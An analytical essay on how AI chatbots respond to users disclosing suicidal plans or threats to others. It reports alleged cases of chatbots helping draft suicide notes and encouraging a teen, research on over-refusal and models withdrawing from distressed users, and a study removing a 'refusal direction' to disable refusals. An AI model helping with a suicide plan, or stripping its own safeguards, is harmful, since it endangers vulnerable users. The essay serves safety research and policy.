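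A farewell letter is harder to refuse because helping with one can look like kindness. Sophie Rottenberg took her own life after confiding in a ChatGPT-based therapist she called Harry, her mother, Laura Reiley, told RNZ in *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*. Dr Whiteside, a clinician, told Psychiatric Times (2025) that Sophie's last words had not sounded like her. Her mother later learned that Sophie had asked the chatbot to improve the note so it would hurt her family less. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT helped him write the first draft of his note, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*. Worry about family can keep a person from acting, and a letter that seems to settle that worry may remove a reason to wait.

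Some users will write a suicide note themselves and ask only for help with the grammar. OpenAI generally lets its models edit or translate sensitive text that a user supplies, reasoning that the user already has it. But this exception does not override OpenAI's rule against enabling self-harm, so the assistant should not edit the note either. It can offer to help the user write to a friend tonight and say that they have been thinking about dying. However, a woman with a terminal illness who wants to leave letters for her children should get the help she asks for.

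Recent models still have trouble with such requests. In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide. Many of the remaining failures came when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as wording a farewell note or writing a story that seemed to be about the user's own death. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios (2026) that models are poor at detecting the distress behind these requests. Increasingly, models urge the user to seek support but still supply what they asked for in the same reply. This is an improvement on older models, which more often supplied it without expressing any concern.

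Users can also ask for help indirectly. In the test scenarios in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), the simulated user spends nine exchanges developing a delusion, then proposes to act on it and asks for practical help, sometimes without saying so outright. By then the request looks like the next step in a shared project. The company Mpathic found that six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but had trouble when the risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

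| Request after the disclosure | Why its meaning has changed | What the assistant can offer |
|---|---|---|
| A farewell letter | It prepares for the death and may ease a reason to wait | A message to someone he trusts, for tonight |
| A timetable for Friday | It settles when and how he will act | A plan for spending Friday with company |
| An address or opening hours | He may mean to act there, or to find someone there | The address of a clinic or a friend |
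| A story about a man who joins the voices | It rehearses the death and may make it attractive | A real account of someone who got through a crisis |

The assistant can help with most other requests. If he wants a recipe, it should give him one, because refusing everything he asks would effectively end the conversation. It should consider more carefully any requests about the day, the place, a person who might get hurt, or what he would leave behind.

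### Assistants that can buy, book and send

Besides wording the letter, an assistant with access to the man's email and bank card could send it at eight on Friday morning, or buy what he needs and have it delivered on Thursday.

One of OpenAI's October 2025 examples comes close to this. A user who has not slept for two nights and feels close to universal truths asks the model to search for tomorrow's cheapest flights to Iceland. OpenAI wants the model to suggest rest and a talk with a professional or someone the user trusts, and it counts listing the flights as a violation. By the same reasoning, the model certainly shouldn't book a flight.

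After a disclosure, the assistant should stop any purchase, booking, payment or delivery connected with the plan, and any message timed to go out on or after the date. It should also check the tasks that the man set up before Tuesday. A letter he scheduled a week ago may have looked harmless then, and it will go out without another request from him. The assistant should not pass any of these tasks to another program. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI now tells its models not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly.

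The assistant has to tell the man what it has stopped. Pretending that a website was down would mean lying to someone who may already suspect it of deceiving him, and he could still place the order himself. Leaving its own tasks unfinished is a form of refusal, but cancelling something he has already bought or locking him out of his accounts goes further and should normally require his agreement.

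Some tasks become more useful after a disclosure. The assistant can send the message to his friend, book a doctor's appointment or order him some food, provided he agrees. It should not contact people on its own initiative. In another of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user reports a stranger outside the house. OpenAI wants the model to recommend calling emergency services and marks "I'm contacting the police for you right now" as overstepping. The studies by Judd, Goel and Transluce, which supply most of the evidence in this area, scored what models wrote but not what they bought or sent, so these rules for agents are based on analogy.

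### What research on suicide reporting adds

An AI should refuse to provide some content because of how it may affect the reader, whatever the reader plans to do with it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of news coverage. In 1974, David Phillips found that suicides rose after front-page newspaper stories about a suicide. He called this the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel whose suicide readers were said to have imitated. In 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled later studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. General reporting on suicide had no clear effect.

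In 2010, Niederkrotenthaler and other colleagues found the opposite pattern for a different kind of story in Austrian newspapers. Suicide rates tended to be lower after articles about people who had considered suicide and coped without attempting it. The researchers named this the Papageno effect, after the bird-catcher in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, who plans to kill himself until three boys remind him of an alternative. The evidence for this effect is more limited. In later trials, stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among more vulnerable people but did not clearly make anyone more willing to seek help.

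The World Health Organization draws on both lines of research in its guidance for journalists. It asks them not to describe the method or location, not to romanticise a suicide or present it as a solution, and to include stories of coping and details of where to get help. The #chatsafe guidelines, first published in 2018 by the Australian youth mental health organisation Orygen, apply similar advice to young people's social media posts and explain how to respond to a friend who may be at risk. Orygen chose the items by asking experts and young people which ones they agreed on, so the guidelines reflect informed opinion rather than tested treatments.

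A private chat may be less dangerous than a front-page story in some ways and more dangerous in others. Some of the Werther effect probably depends on publicity, because readers identify with a famous person and see the death treated as important. A chat has only one reader and involves no celebrity. But unlike nearly all newspaper readers, that person may already have a plan with a date, and he can ask for more detail and get an answer written just for him. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences.

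The advice against describing methods transfers best, because a person who intends to die can use the information wherever he finds it. Extending the advice against glorifying suicide to chatbots is also reasonable. Whiteside wants chatbots to have "hard stops" on language that romanticises suicide, such as "going home". "Joining them" similarly makes death sound attractive, so the assistant should not adopt the phrase or write a story around it.

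The Papageno research gives the assistant some reason to mention people who heard voices, planned to die and found help. The assistant has no such experience itself and must not invent one. A man who thinks the voices have chosen him may not see himself in a stranger's recovery. #chatsafe's advice on answering a friend fits his situation better than any guidance written for newspapers, though it assumes that a person is replying. None of this guidance advises against using the word "suicide".

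### Turning off refusal

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can lead it to turn away people who have not asked for anything dangerous. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 3,247 social-media posts from three collections on suicide and self-harm. The models answered each post under four conditions: with no extra information, with labels describing the post's content, with a response protocol that clinicians helped write, and with both. Another model judged whether each reply refused to engage and whether it had any of 29 faults, such as ignoring the distress, giving wrong information or agreeing uncritically.

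With no extra information, Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 10% to 19%. Most of the other models rarely did. Faults were much more common. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 18% to 64% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model.

The labels made models refuse less often but did not make their answers safer. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. The protocol worked far better, significantly reducing faults in 22 of 24 comparisons, and in all 24 when the models also had the labels.

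Goel and colleagues then looked for refusal inside the models. As a model processes text, its internal state at each step is a long list of numbers, which mathematicians treat as a vector, **h**. The researchers averaged these states over ordinary harmful requests and over harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide, and took the difference between the averages as a "refusal direction". They could then remove that direction while the model wrote:

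**h′** = **h** − (**h** · **d**) **d**

Here **d** is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The part in brackets measures how far the state points in that direction, and the subtraction removes that amount. Removing the refusal direction cut Phi-4-mini's refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 12%, while removing a random direction made almost no difference.

The same change reduced refusals of suicidal posts, which suggests that models turn suicidal people away partly through a mechanism for blocking harmful requests. The table shows how else the responses to the Reddit posts changed. The researchers deliberately included many posts that each model had refused.

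| | Refused or deflected | Named the risk of suicide or self-harm | Had at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, unchanged | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Phi-4-mini, refusal direction removed | 19% | 38% | 71% |
| Phi-4-mini, with protocol and labels | 2% | 100% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 34% | 74% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal direction removed | under 1% | 53% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with protocol and labels | under 1% | 100% | 3% |

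Without the refusal direction, both models answered more people but mentioned the danger less often and made more mistakes. When the researchers restored the refusal-related part of Phi-4-mini while it followed the protocol, refusals rose to 10.5% but faults stayed below 4%, so the protocol did more than prevent refusals.

Goel and colleagues argue that a model should decide whether to refuse based on the specific help a person requests, such as instructions for self-harm, and keep responding to their distress. Their results are good evidence against refusing to discuss the subject and against removing refusals altogether. They are weaker evidence for combining refusal with continued conversation, because the researchers tested responses to disclosures and did not test whether a model could decline to write a farewell letter and keep talking. Each post was also a single message, with no prior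 weeks of agreement between the user and the model. The protocol may have included some of the same criteria the judge used to score responses.

### Kind replies that close the subject

A model can also withdraw while sounding sympathetic. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message. They then assessed 829 replies from one open model, OLMo-2-32b.

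Almost every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 14% invited the client to say more about the problem. Invitations became rarer as the client disclosed more. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% overall and 0.8% when that message came seventh. The model became more likely to name the risk over the same messages, so the decline in invitations was not simply a failure to detect the risk.

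Judd and colleagues suggest that people who have told a chatbot what they could not tell anyone else may feel rejected by this and stop looking for help. They did not test that on users, and they studied only one model, which newer ones have surpassed. Sentio University's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six major models and found that none met basic clinical standards for high-risk situations. The better reply to version A ends with a question to keep the subject open, since ending with a list of services may look like a goodbye.

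### Whether the assistant should stay

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in California in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August and amended their complaint in October. They allege that in 2022 OpenAI's guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI instead instructed it to keep talking and not to "change or quit the conversation". They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide off its list of prohibited content and told the model only to take care in risky situations. They allege that OpenAI weakened its protections to keep people using ChatGPT.

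The published rules confirm part of the wording but not the motive. The October 2025 *Model Spec* still told the model to "never change or quit the conversation" about mental health. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not encourage self-harm" and "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" among the sections of the February 2025 edition. Whatever rules OpenAI had moved, it had not permitted the model to assist a suicide.

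OpenAI describes refusal and support as two parts of one response. In *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025), published the day the Raines sued, it wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. Early 2023 is before the change the family complains of. In its court reply that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, argued that he had broken its terms of use, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. None of this rebuts the allegation that ChatGPT also gave him help it should have refused.

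The best argument for ending the chat is that every further exchange gives the AI another chance to fail. In the same August post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, then break its own rules after many more messages. Two months later, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, but this is the company's own figure, and some failures remain.

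Sophie Rottenberg's case shows what a user might lose when a chatbot ends a conversation. Her family, her best friend and her therapist did not know how much danger she was in, her mother told NPR in a story carried by MPR News (2026). Her conversations with the chatbot ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Ending them would have closed the one place she had disclosed the danger, and removed a chance to persuade her to tell someone else. But keeping the conversation open did not bring anyone else in, so continuing to talk does not by itself protect the user. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith similarly warn that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and that a model taught always to recommend professional help might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person.

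Nobody has compared outcomes for users whose chats ended and users whose chats continued. For now, the case for continuing the chat is stronger, as long as the model keeps refusing to help with the plan. The Raines' most serious allegations concern what ChatGPT supplied, and a model can keep talking without supplying it. If the model has already started helping, transferring the man to a safer model is better than cutting him off, which would leave him with the help he had already received and nobody to talk him out of using it.

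### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority. The October 2025 rule that the model must not "encourage or enable self-harm" is at the top level, so neither a user nor a company building an app on the model can switch it off. The instruction never to quit the conversation is a default, which either of them can override. A company could therefore tell the model to end conversations about suicide, but not to help a user attempt it.

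The self-harm rule also covers indirect statements when the context strongly suggests a credible risk to life, and it requires the model to advise immediate help if the user is in imminent danger. OpenAI gives examples of imminent harm, such as a gas leak, but doesn't specify a number of hours, so it's unclear whether a plan for Friday is imminent on Tuesday. Either way, the man's disclosure would call for a supportive reply focused on safety. In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI added that its models should urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources.

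In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz compared the editions and considered them similar in practice. He quotes a new passage that tells the model to raise consequences a user may have overlooked, but not to treat its guess about what they would decide on reflection as their decision. An assistant can follow that advice by asking the man to postpone his plan for Friday, and it does not have to help him if he says no.

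In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps, mainly as a precaution in case such models have welfare that abuse could harm. Claude may do this as a last resort in persistently harmful or abusive conversations, or when a user asks it to. Anthropic told Claude not to end a conversation when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. Because suicidal intent can rise within hours, this rule is best read as covering a user who says on Tuesday that they plan to kill themselves on Friday.

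### Version B: the neighbour

In version B, the man says he will "make the neighbour stop" on Friday. OpenAI's examples include a user who writes that they want to shoot someone but asks for nothing. It considers a bare "I can't help with that" a minor fault, and prefers a reply that suggests talking to someone the user trusts or a professional. The assistant could write:

> You sound worn out by this. I don't believe your neighbour is interfering with the broadcasts, and I won't help with anything that could hurt or frighten him. I'm asking you to please keep away from him tonight. What do you mean when you say you'll make him stop?

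OpenAI also tells its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to help with something potentially illegal. Here, the assistant has already said what it won't do, and it asks about intent because someone may be in danger. If the man answers that he only wants to talk to his neighbour, that is somewhat reassuring, but the assistant should still refuse what it refused before, because a man who meant to attack his neighbour could give the same answer.

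On Wednesday the user might ask when the neighbour usually gets home, where the neighbour works, or how to word a note to push under his door. The assistant should refuse all of these requests. It should also decline to list the dates on which the neighbour supposedly interfered with the signal, because the list would look like proof and strengthen the user's motive. If the user has asked the assistant to order something for Friday that he could use against the neighbour, it should stop the order and tell him.

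A complaint to the landlord is less clear-cut. It is a peaceful alternative to a confrontation, but the assistant can't present the interference as fact, and an accusation could start the confrontation that the complaint was meant to avoid. The assistant could help him write that he is sleeping badly and needs someone to talk to, and suggest that he send this to a friend or a doctor instead of the landlord.

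The assistant can refuse more readily here than in version A, because a needless refusal would cause the man some irritation, while wrongly helping him could lead to the injury of someone who doesn't know there is anything to fear. Ending the chat would not make the neighbour safer. If the man says he is going next door now, the assistant should ask him to stay where he is and call emergency services. If he only repeats his request for the neighbour's hours, it can refuse again in one sentence and return to the question he has not answered.

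## Referral to crisis lines and to people the user trusts

If the assistant refuses to help with the plan for Friday and keeps talking to the man, still nobody else knows about the plan. Referral means telling him how to reach people who can help and letting him decide whether to contact them. Most chatbots today do this by showing a phone number on a banner. He still has to work out whom to contact first and how soon, and he may not want to call anyone.

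### How the banner appears

Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm describes what happens when someone writes about suicide in the Claude app. Claude writes a reply, and is trained to respond with empathy and steer people towards human support. At the same time, a classifier, a small AI model that scans the conversation, decides whether to show a banner with crisis services. The banner is deliberately easy to trigger, and can also appear when a user is worried about somebody else or when a story centres on suicide.

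The services on the banner come from ThroughLine, which selects them from its directory of helplines based on the user's region. An American user sees 988 or Crisis Text Line, and a British user sees Samaritans. The directory covers 178 countries, according to ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams*.

The banner may also offer a safety-plan tool from the nonprofit Koko, which takes about five minutes and needs no account. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the company sends nothing from the chat to Koko or to the helplines. Once the banner has appeared, it does not reappear for about two hours, which could be a problem when a user discloses a plan gradually over an evening. If the man mentions dying at eight o'clock, dismisses the banner, and at nine says he has chosen Friday, he will not see a second banner, so the model has to include the referral in its reply.

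The protocol mentions the "specificity and imminency" of suicide risk only in a passage about concerns that reach Anthropic outside its automated detection, such as reports from users or third parties. As described in the published protocol, a man who says he plans to kill himself on Friday gets the same banner as a man who sometimes wishes he were dead, though Anthropic may have internal rules that it has not published. The date would apparently count in Anthropic's assessment if the first man's sister reported it, but his own message might only bring up a list of helplines.

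### What Anthropic's tests measured

Anthropic tests whether Claude replies appropriately, both to single messages and over longer conversations with a simulated user. Its recent models reply appropriately to about 99% of single messages that pose a risk. Longer conversations are harder, and the results depend heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's own app. The table shows Anthropic's figures for the share of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm in which each model behaved appropriately throughout.

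| Model | Without the app's instructions | With the app's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 100% |

The margins of error are as wide as 14 percentage points, so the differences between models mean little, but all four models did much better with the instructions. Other companies that build products on Claude have to write their own instructions, and the banner is part of Anthropic's own app, so their users could get the weaker replies and no banner.

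In December 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 without the app's instructions. Anthropic has since updated its tests, which may explain some of the drop. It also acknowledged that its Fable 5 model had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with this. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes outside researchers who thought the company had given the decline too little prominence, under a reassuring headline. They found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

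One of the December tests comes closer to the man's situation. Anthropic had newer models continue, from the middle, real conversations in which users had expressed mental health struggles or suicidal thoughts. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. In a separate test on conversations that might already have become sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time. The tests used different conversations, but they suggest that a model may learn to offer a helpline well before it learns to stop agreeing with the user.

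Anthropic's reviewers also read the Fable 5.1 transcripts and found that the model asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor and did not promise that a crisis line would never contact emergency services. However, it sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services, which can put someone off calling a crisis line even when the reply gives the right number.

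Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes an outside test of Claude in which testers posed as teenagers. One tester described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused to get help. Claude kept directing the tester to real-world help and showed a panel from which the tester could call or text 988 without leaving the app. But the testers criticised Claude for asking follow-up questions in most exchanges, because they wanted it to hand a user in crisis over to someone else quickly.

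That seems to conflict with the study by Judd and colleagues, who criticised a model for rarely inviting clients to say more. The two are mostly compatible if the assistant asks questions with a purpose. Asking "Who could be with you on Friday?" helps involve another person, while asking "What did the voices say after that?" keeps the man talking to the assistant.

### What other companies offer

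Saltz and Leibowicz compared companies' published practices as of February 2026. Nearly all the companies pointed users to crisis services, but they differed on how much else the chatbot should do. In the example replies they collected, one chatbot acknowledged the user's pain, listed helplines in several countries and suggested a friend, doctor or spiritual leader. Another refused in one sentence and gave a web address.

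In February, Google's published policy was to redirect users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. In April, Google announced a "one-touch" card that lets Gemini users call, text or chat with a hotline (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026, *An update on our mental health work*). The option stays on screen for the rest of the conversation, which avoids the two-hour gap in Claude. Google also promised hotlines $30 million over three years. The redesign came as lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm were mounting (KQED, *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*).

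ChatGPT shows a small message, such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in", with local services from ThroughLine. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, pages that a user views in the company's Atlas browser can also trigger the message. In October 2024, the companion app Character.AI, which is not in Saltz and Leibowicz's tables, announced a pop-up that directs users to the American suicide lifeline when they type certain phrases.

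| Company | Route to human help | What else the company has published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Banner with local helplines and a safety-plan tool | Claude should stay supportive and encourage human contact |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Message with local helplines, plus an optional trusted contact | ChatGPT may suggest calming exercises |
| Google (Gemini) | Card for calling, texting or chatting with a hotline | Gemini should encourage users to seek help |
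| Meta (Llama models) | Depends on the developer who builds the app | A separate safety model can label and block self-harm content |
| xAI (Grok) | Crisis resources, reportedly shown inconsistently | Users may not promote or facilitate self-harm |
| Character.AI | Pop-up with the American lifeline | Certain phrases trigger it |

Other developers can download the models in the Meta row, so a user's access to help depends on whether the developer switched on the safeguards. A pop-up triggered by set phrases would probably miss "join them". If the assistant asks the man directly whether he is thinking about killing himself, a plain yes is also something the company's software can detect.

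As of February 2026, none of these companies appeared to connect suicidal users directly to a human counsellor. They offered a number or a link, and the user had to start again with someone who knew nothing about the previous weeks.

### The legal duty to refer

By late October 2026, eleven American states had twelve laws requiring companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, according to Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026). New York's took effect on 5 November 2025. It bars anyone from operating an AI companion there without a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation and self-harm and includes a notice referring the user to a service such as 988 (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion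 Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

California's SB 243 goes further in some respects by requiring operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and letting people injured by a violation sue, according to the text in ETO's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would also have required regular independent audits, but lawmakers dropped that requirement.

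These laws fit version A better than version B. A New York bill described in LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025) would also have required a protocol for possible physical harm to others. But the duty New York enacted covers only suicide and self-harm, so a threat against the neighbour does not trigger it. It also does not distinguish between a passing thought and a plan for Friday.

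Companies may dispute whether a general assistant is a companion. New York's law covers systems that simulate a human relationship in sustained, personal conversations. That could describe the man's evening conversations with his assistant, even if the company sells it for office work. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were seeking exemptions from such rules for some of their key products.

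The phrase "evidence-based" is also disputed. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, knows of no accurate, widely validated method for predicting suicide outside clinical settings that would work at the scale of chatbot use. Models recognise explicit statements fairly well but can miss passive ones. In one test, someone wrote "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen." The chatbot treated this as a philosophical remark and offered no crisis resources.

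Hanson also sees a conflict with privacy law. To infer that a user is suicidal, a company has to analyse and keep sensitive information, and in Washington State even an inference about someone's mental health can count as protected health data. Oregon's 2026 law covers self-harm "intent", which may require still more inference. Connecticut requires "clinical best practices and expertise" rather than "evidence-based methods", which may be no clearer. A company that misinterprets these standards could face private lawsuits in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington.

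The objection is strong against software that claims to predict who will attempt suicide, but weaker against the wording of the California law, which concerns measuring ideation. Clinicians already measure ideation by asking, with tools such as the Columbia scale, and a chatbot can ask too. A user who answers a direct question knows what they are disclosing, although the company still has to protect the answer.

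### Whether people follow a referral

California will learn how many referrals companies issue, but not how many users follow them. Lines for Life, an Oregon crisis-line operator, argues in *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* that reporting will let the state measure the real-world effect of its safeguards. Measuring that effect would take data on what users did next, because a company could double its referrals by showing its banner more often.

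The most relevant experiment is a randomised trial that Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues published in 2019, with users of Koko's app whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% of them said they were "very likely" to use the crisis services the app suggested. The most common reasons for not using them were that people just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

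Some participants then received a short automated exercise that addressed their reasons for not calling. Several hours later, this group reported 23% higher use of crisis services. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and the result relies on self-reports, so the true effect could be smaller. The trial still gives an assistant good reason to ask what is stopping someone from calling, which takes one message and does little harm if it fails.

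Saltz and Leibowicz describe QPR (question, persuade, refer), a training method for ordinary people. A banner performs only the last step. The assistant can also question the man and persuade him to accept help, as long as it does not use his attachment to it as pressure. Saying "If you cared about me, you'd call" would be manipulative and would deepen the relationship that has kept him from telling anyone else.

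Some users may not want to be referred to a person. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists this preference among the field's unsolved problems. The preference makes sense if someone fears the police or a forced hospital stay, or has had a bad experience with a helpline. The man has a further reason, because his assistant agreed with him about the broadcasts and a counsellor probably won't.

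Clinicians distinguish between giving someone a number and a "warm handoff", in which the first helper brings the person directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2023 study by Anand and Desai, in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. But the mental health service was in the same clinic as the referring doctors. The study also reported a correlation, so families who accepted an immediate introduction may have been more willing to get help anyway.

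A direct handover from a chatbot would be harder to arrange. The company would need the user's permission to share a summary, and a counsellor would have to be free to take over. If the assistant promised the man a person and he reached a queue instead, he might be less likely to try again. The clinic study is therefore a good reason to test direct handovers, but it does not show that they would work between a chatbot and a crisis line. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop in March 2026 considered the problem largely unsolved.

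### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional feature that lets an adult user name another adult, such as a friend or relative, whom the company may alert (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The user agrees to this form of escalation in advance.

The user enters the trusted contact's email address and, preferably, a phone number. ChatGPT sends an invitation that explains the role, and the feature works only if the person accepts within a week. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose somebody else. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature is available only in personal accounts, not in those run by an employer or university.

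Nothing more happens until OpenAI's automated monitoring detects a conversation about suicide that may indicate a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then tells the user that it may notify the user's chosen contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. OpenAI gives this notice before it sends any conversation to its reviewers, so the user has a chance to speak to the contact first. But users can remove the contact from their settings at any time, and someone who doesn't want anyone to know may try to do so at this point.

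A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case and aims to finish in under an hour. If they think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's sample message says that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to get in touch with the user. It includes advice on how to help, but no transcript or details of the chat.

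Keeping the transcript private makes it easier for people to sign up, but the sample message doesn't convey the urgency of a dated plan. If a man has a plan for Friday and his sister learns on Tuesday night only that suicide "came up", she might wait until the weekend to call. When the reviewers have seen a near date, OpenAI could add "please contact him tonight", which would convey the urgency without repeating anything he wrote.

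OpenAI also acknowledges that Trusted Contact has limits. Each user can name only one person, who may be asleep or on a plane. The alerts cover suicide and self-harm, so they would not help the neighbour in version B. OpenAI warns that the feature is not an emergency service and that nobody should rely on it alone. Setting it up on the night of a disclosure could also be too late, because the contact might not open an invitation sent on Tuesday until after Friday. If the man hasn't already named a contact, he should message a friend directly.

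The feature grew out of alerts for parents, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and OpenAI may alert the parent if reviewers see signs of acute distress. An adult can choose a friend as their contact and later remove them, but a teenager's alerts go to the linked parent. OpenAI also notifies the parent if the teenager unlinks the account, which makes it harder for a frightened teenager to turn off the alerts in secret. This arrangement could put a teenager at risk if the parent is the cause of their distress, and an adult outside the home might be a safer contact.

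### When the contact is part of the danger

A user may name a trusted contact while he is well and later become afraid of that person. If Jonathan Gavalas had named his father in a trusted-contact system like OpenAI's before Gemini allegedly began describing the father as a foreign asset, an alert might have reached the person most determined to help him. But Jonathan might have taken his father's sudden call as proof that he was under surveillance.

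OpenAI's sample alert would not prepare a parent for that reaction. The reviewers have read the conversation, so they would know more about the danger than the person they are asking to step in. They should check whether the chat mentions the contact before sending the alert. If the user has become suspicious of the contact, the alert could suggest phoning before visiting, or bringing someone the user still trusts. This discloses slightly more than the standard message, but a frightened man may react badly if someone he thinks is an enemy appears at his door.

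The greatest danger arises when the contact is the intended victim. Suppose the man in version B had named his neighbour, a former friend, as his contact, and now talks about killing both the neighbour and himself on Friday. His talk of suicide could trigger a message encouraging the neighbour to check in on him. The reviewers should hold that message back and treat the case as a threat to another person. Whether the company should then warn the neighbour or call the police is a separate decision. OpenAI's published steps do not mention checking whether the user has threatened the contact.

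A contact can also be too sympathetic. A friend from an online forum who also believes in the broadcasts may congratulate the man. OpenAI advises users to choose someone they can be honest with and can usually reach. A user whose beliefs have led him into trouble before would do well to choose someone who is also willing to disagree with him. It would also help if he could name two contacts, since one might not share the delusion even if the other does.

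The assistant faces the same problem when it suggests people the user could tell. If the man has written that his sister is working with the neighbour, "call your sister" will sound either naive or sinister. The assistant shouldn't agree that she is against him, but it can ask, "Is there someone else you'd feel all right telling?"

### Fitting the referral to Friday

The date affects which service the user needs first. If the date is Friday, a therapist whose next opening is in two weeks can't help in time. A crisis line offers immediate support, but it does not replace treatment, and OpenAI's help page says it is the wrong place for someone who needs medical attention.

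| What he says about timing | Where the assistant should send him | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| He has hurt himself or may act within minutes | Emergency services or the nearest emergency department | Now, before any more questions |
| He might not wait until Friday | A crisis line, and someone who can come over | During this conversation |
| He feels sure he can wait until Friday | A crisis line, then an urgent mental health assessment | The line tonight, the assessment on Wednesday |
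| He will do it "one day" | A doctor or therapist, with a crisis line for bad nights | An appointment in the next few days |

These timings are a judgement based on how quickly suicidal intent can change, and nobody has tested them with chatbot users. A crisis line can't treat psychosis, so the assessment matters even if he sounds calm.

Calling on Tuesday also leaves time to deal with delays that could be disastrous on Friday. Helplines can be busy, and OpenAI suggests trying again or using text or online chat while waiting. A clinic may be closed until morning, and a friend may not answer.

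The assistant should offer one service first and keep the others in reserve, because a man in distress may not get through a list of six. It can also help him with the opening message, so that he doesn't have to explain several weeks from the beginning. He could text a crisis line:

> I live alone and I've been hearing voices on the radio. I'm planning to join them on Friday, and that means I would die. I haven't told anyone except an AI.

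Any message the assistant drafts for a crisis counsellor should include only what the user has confirmed, and the user should decide whether to send it. The message lets the counsellor see the date and the danger immediately, which neither ThroughLine's directory nor the banner does. If the user asks whether the counsellor will send the police, the assistant should say that this is uncommon, but that some services do it when they think a life is in immediate danger.

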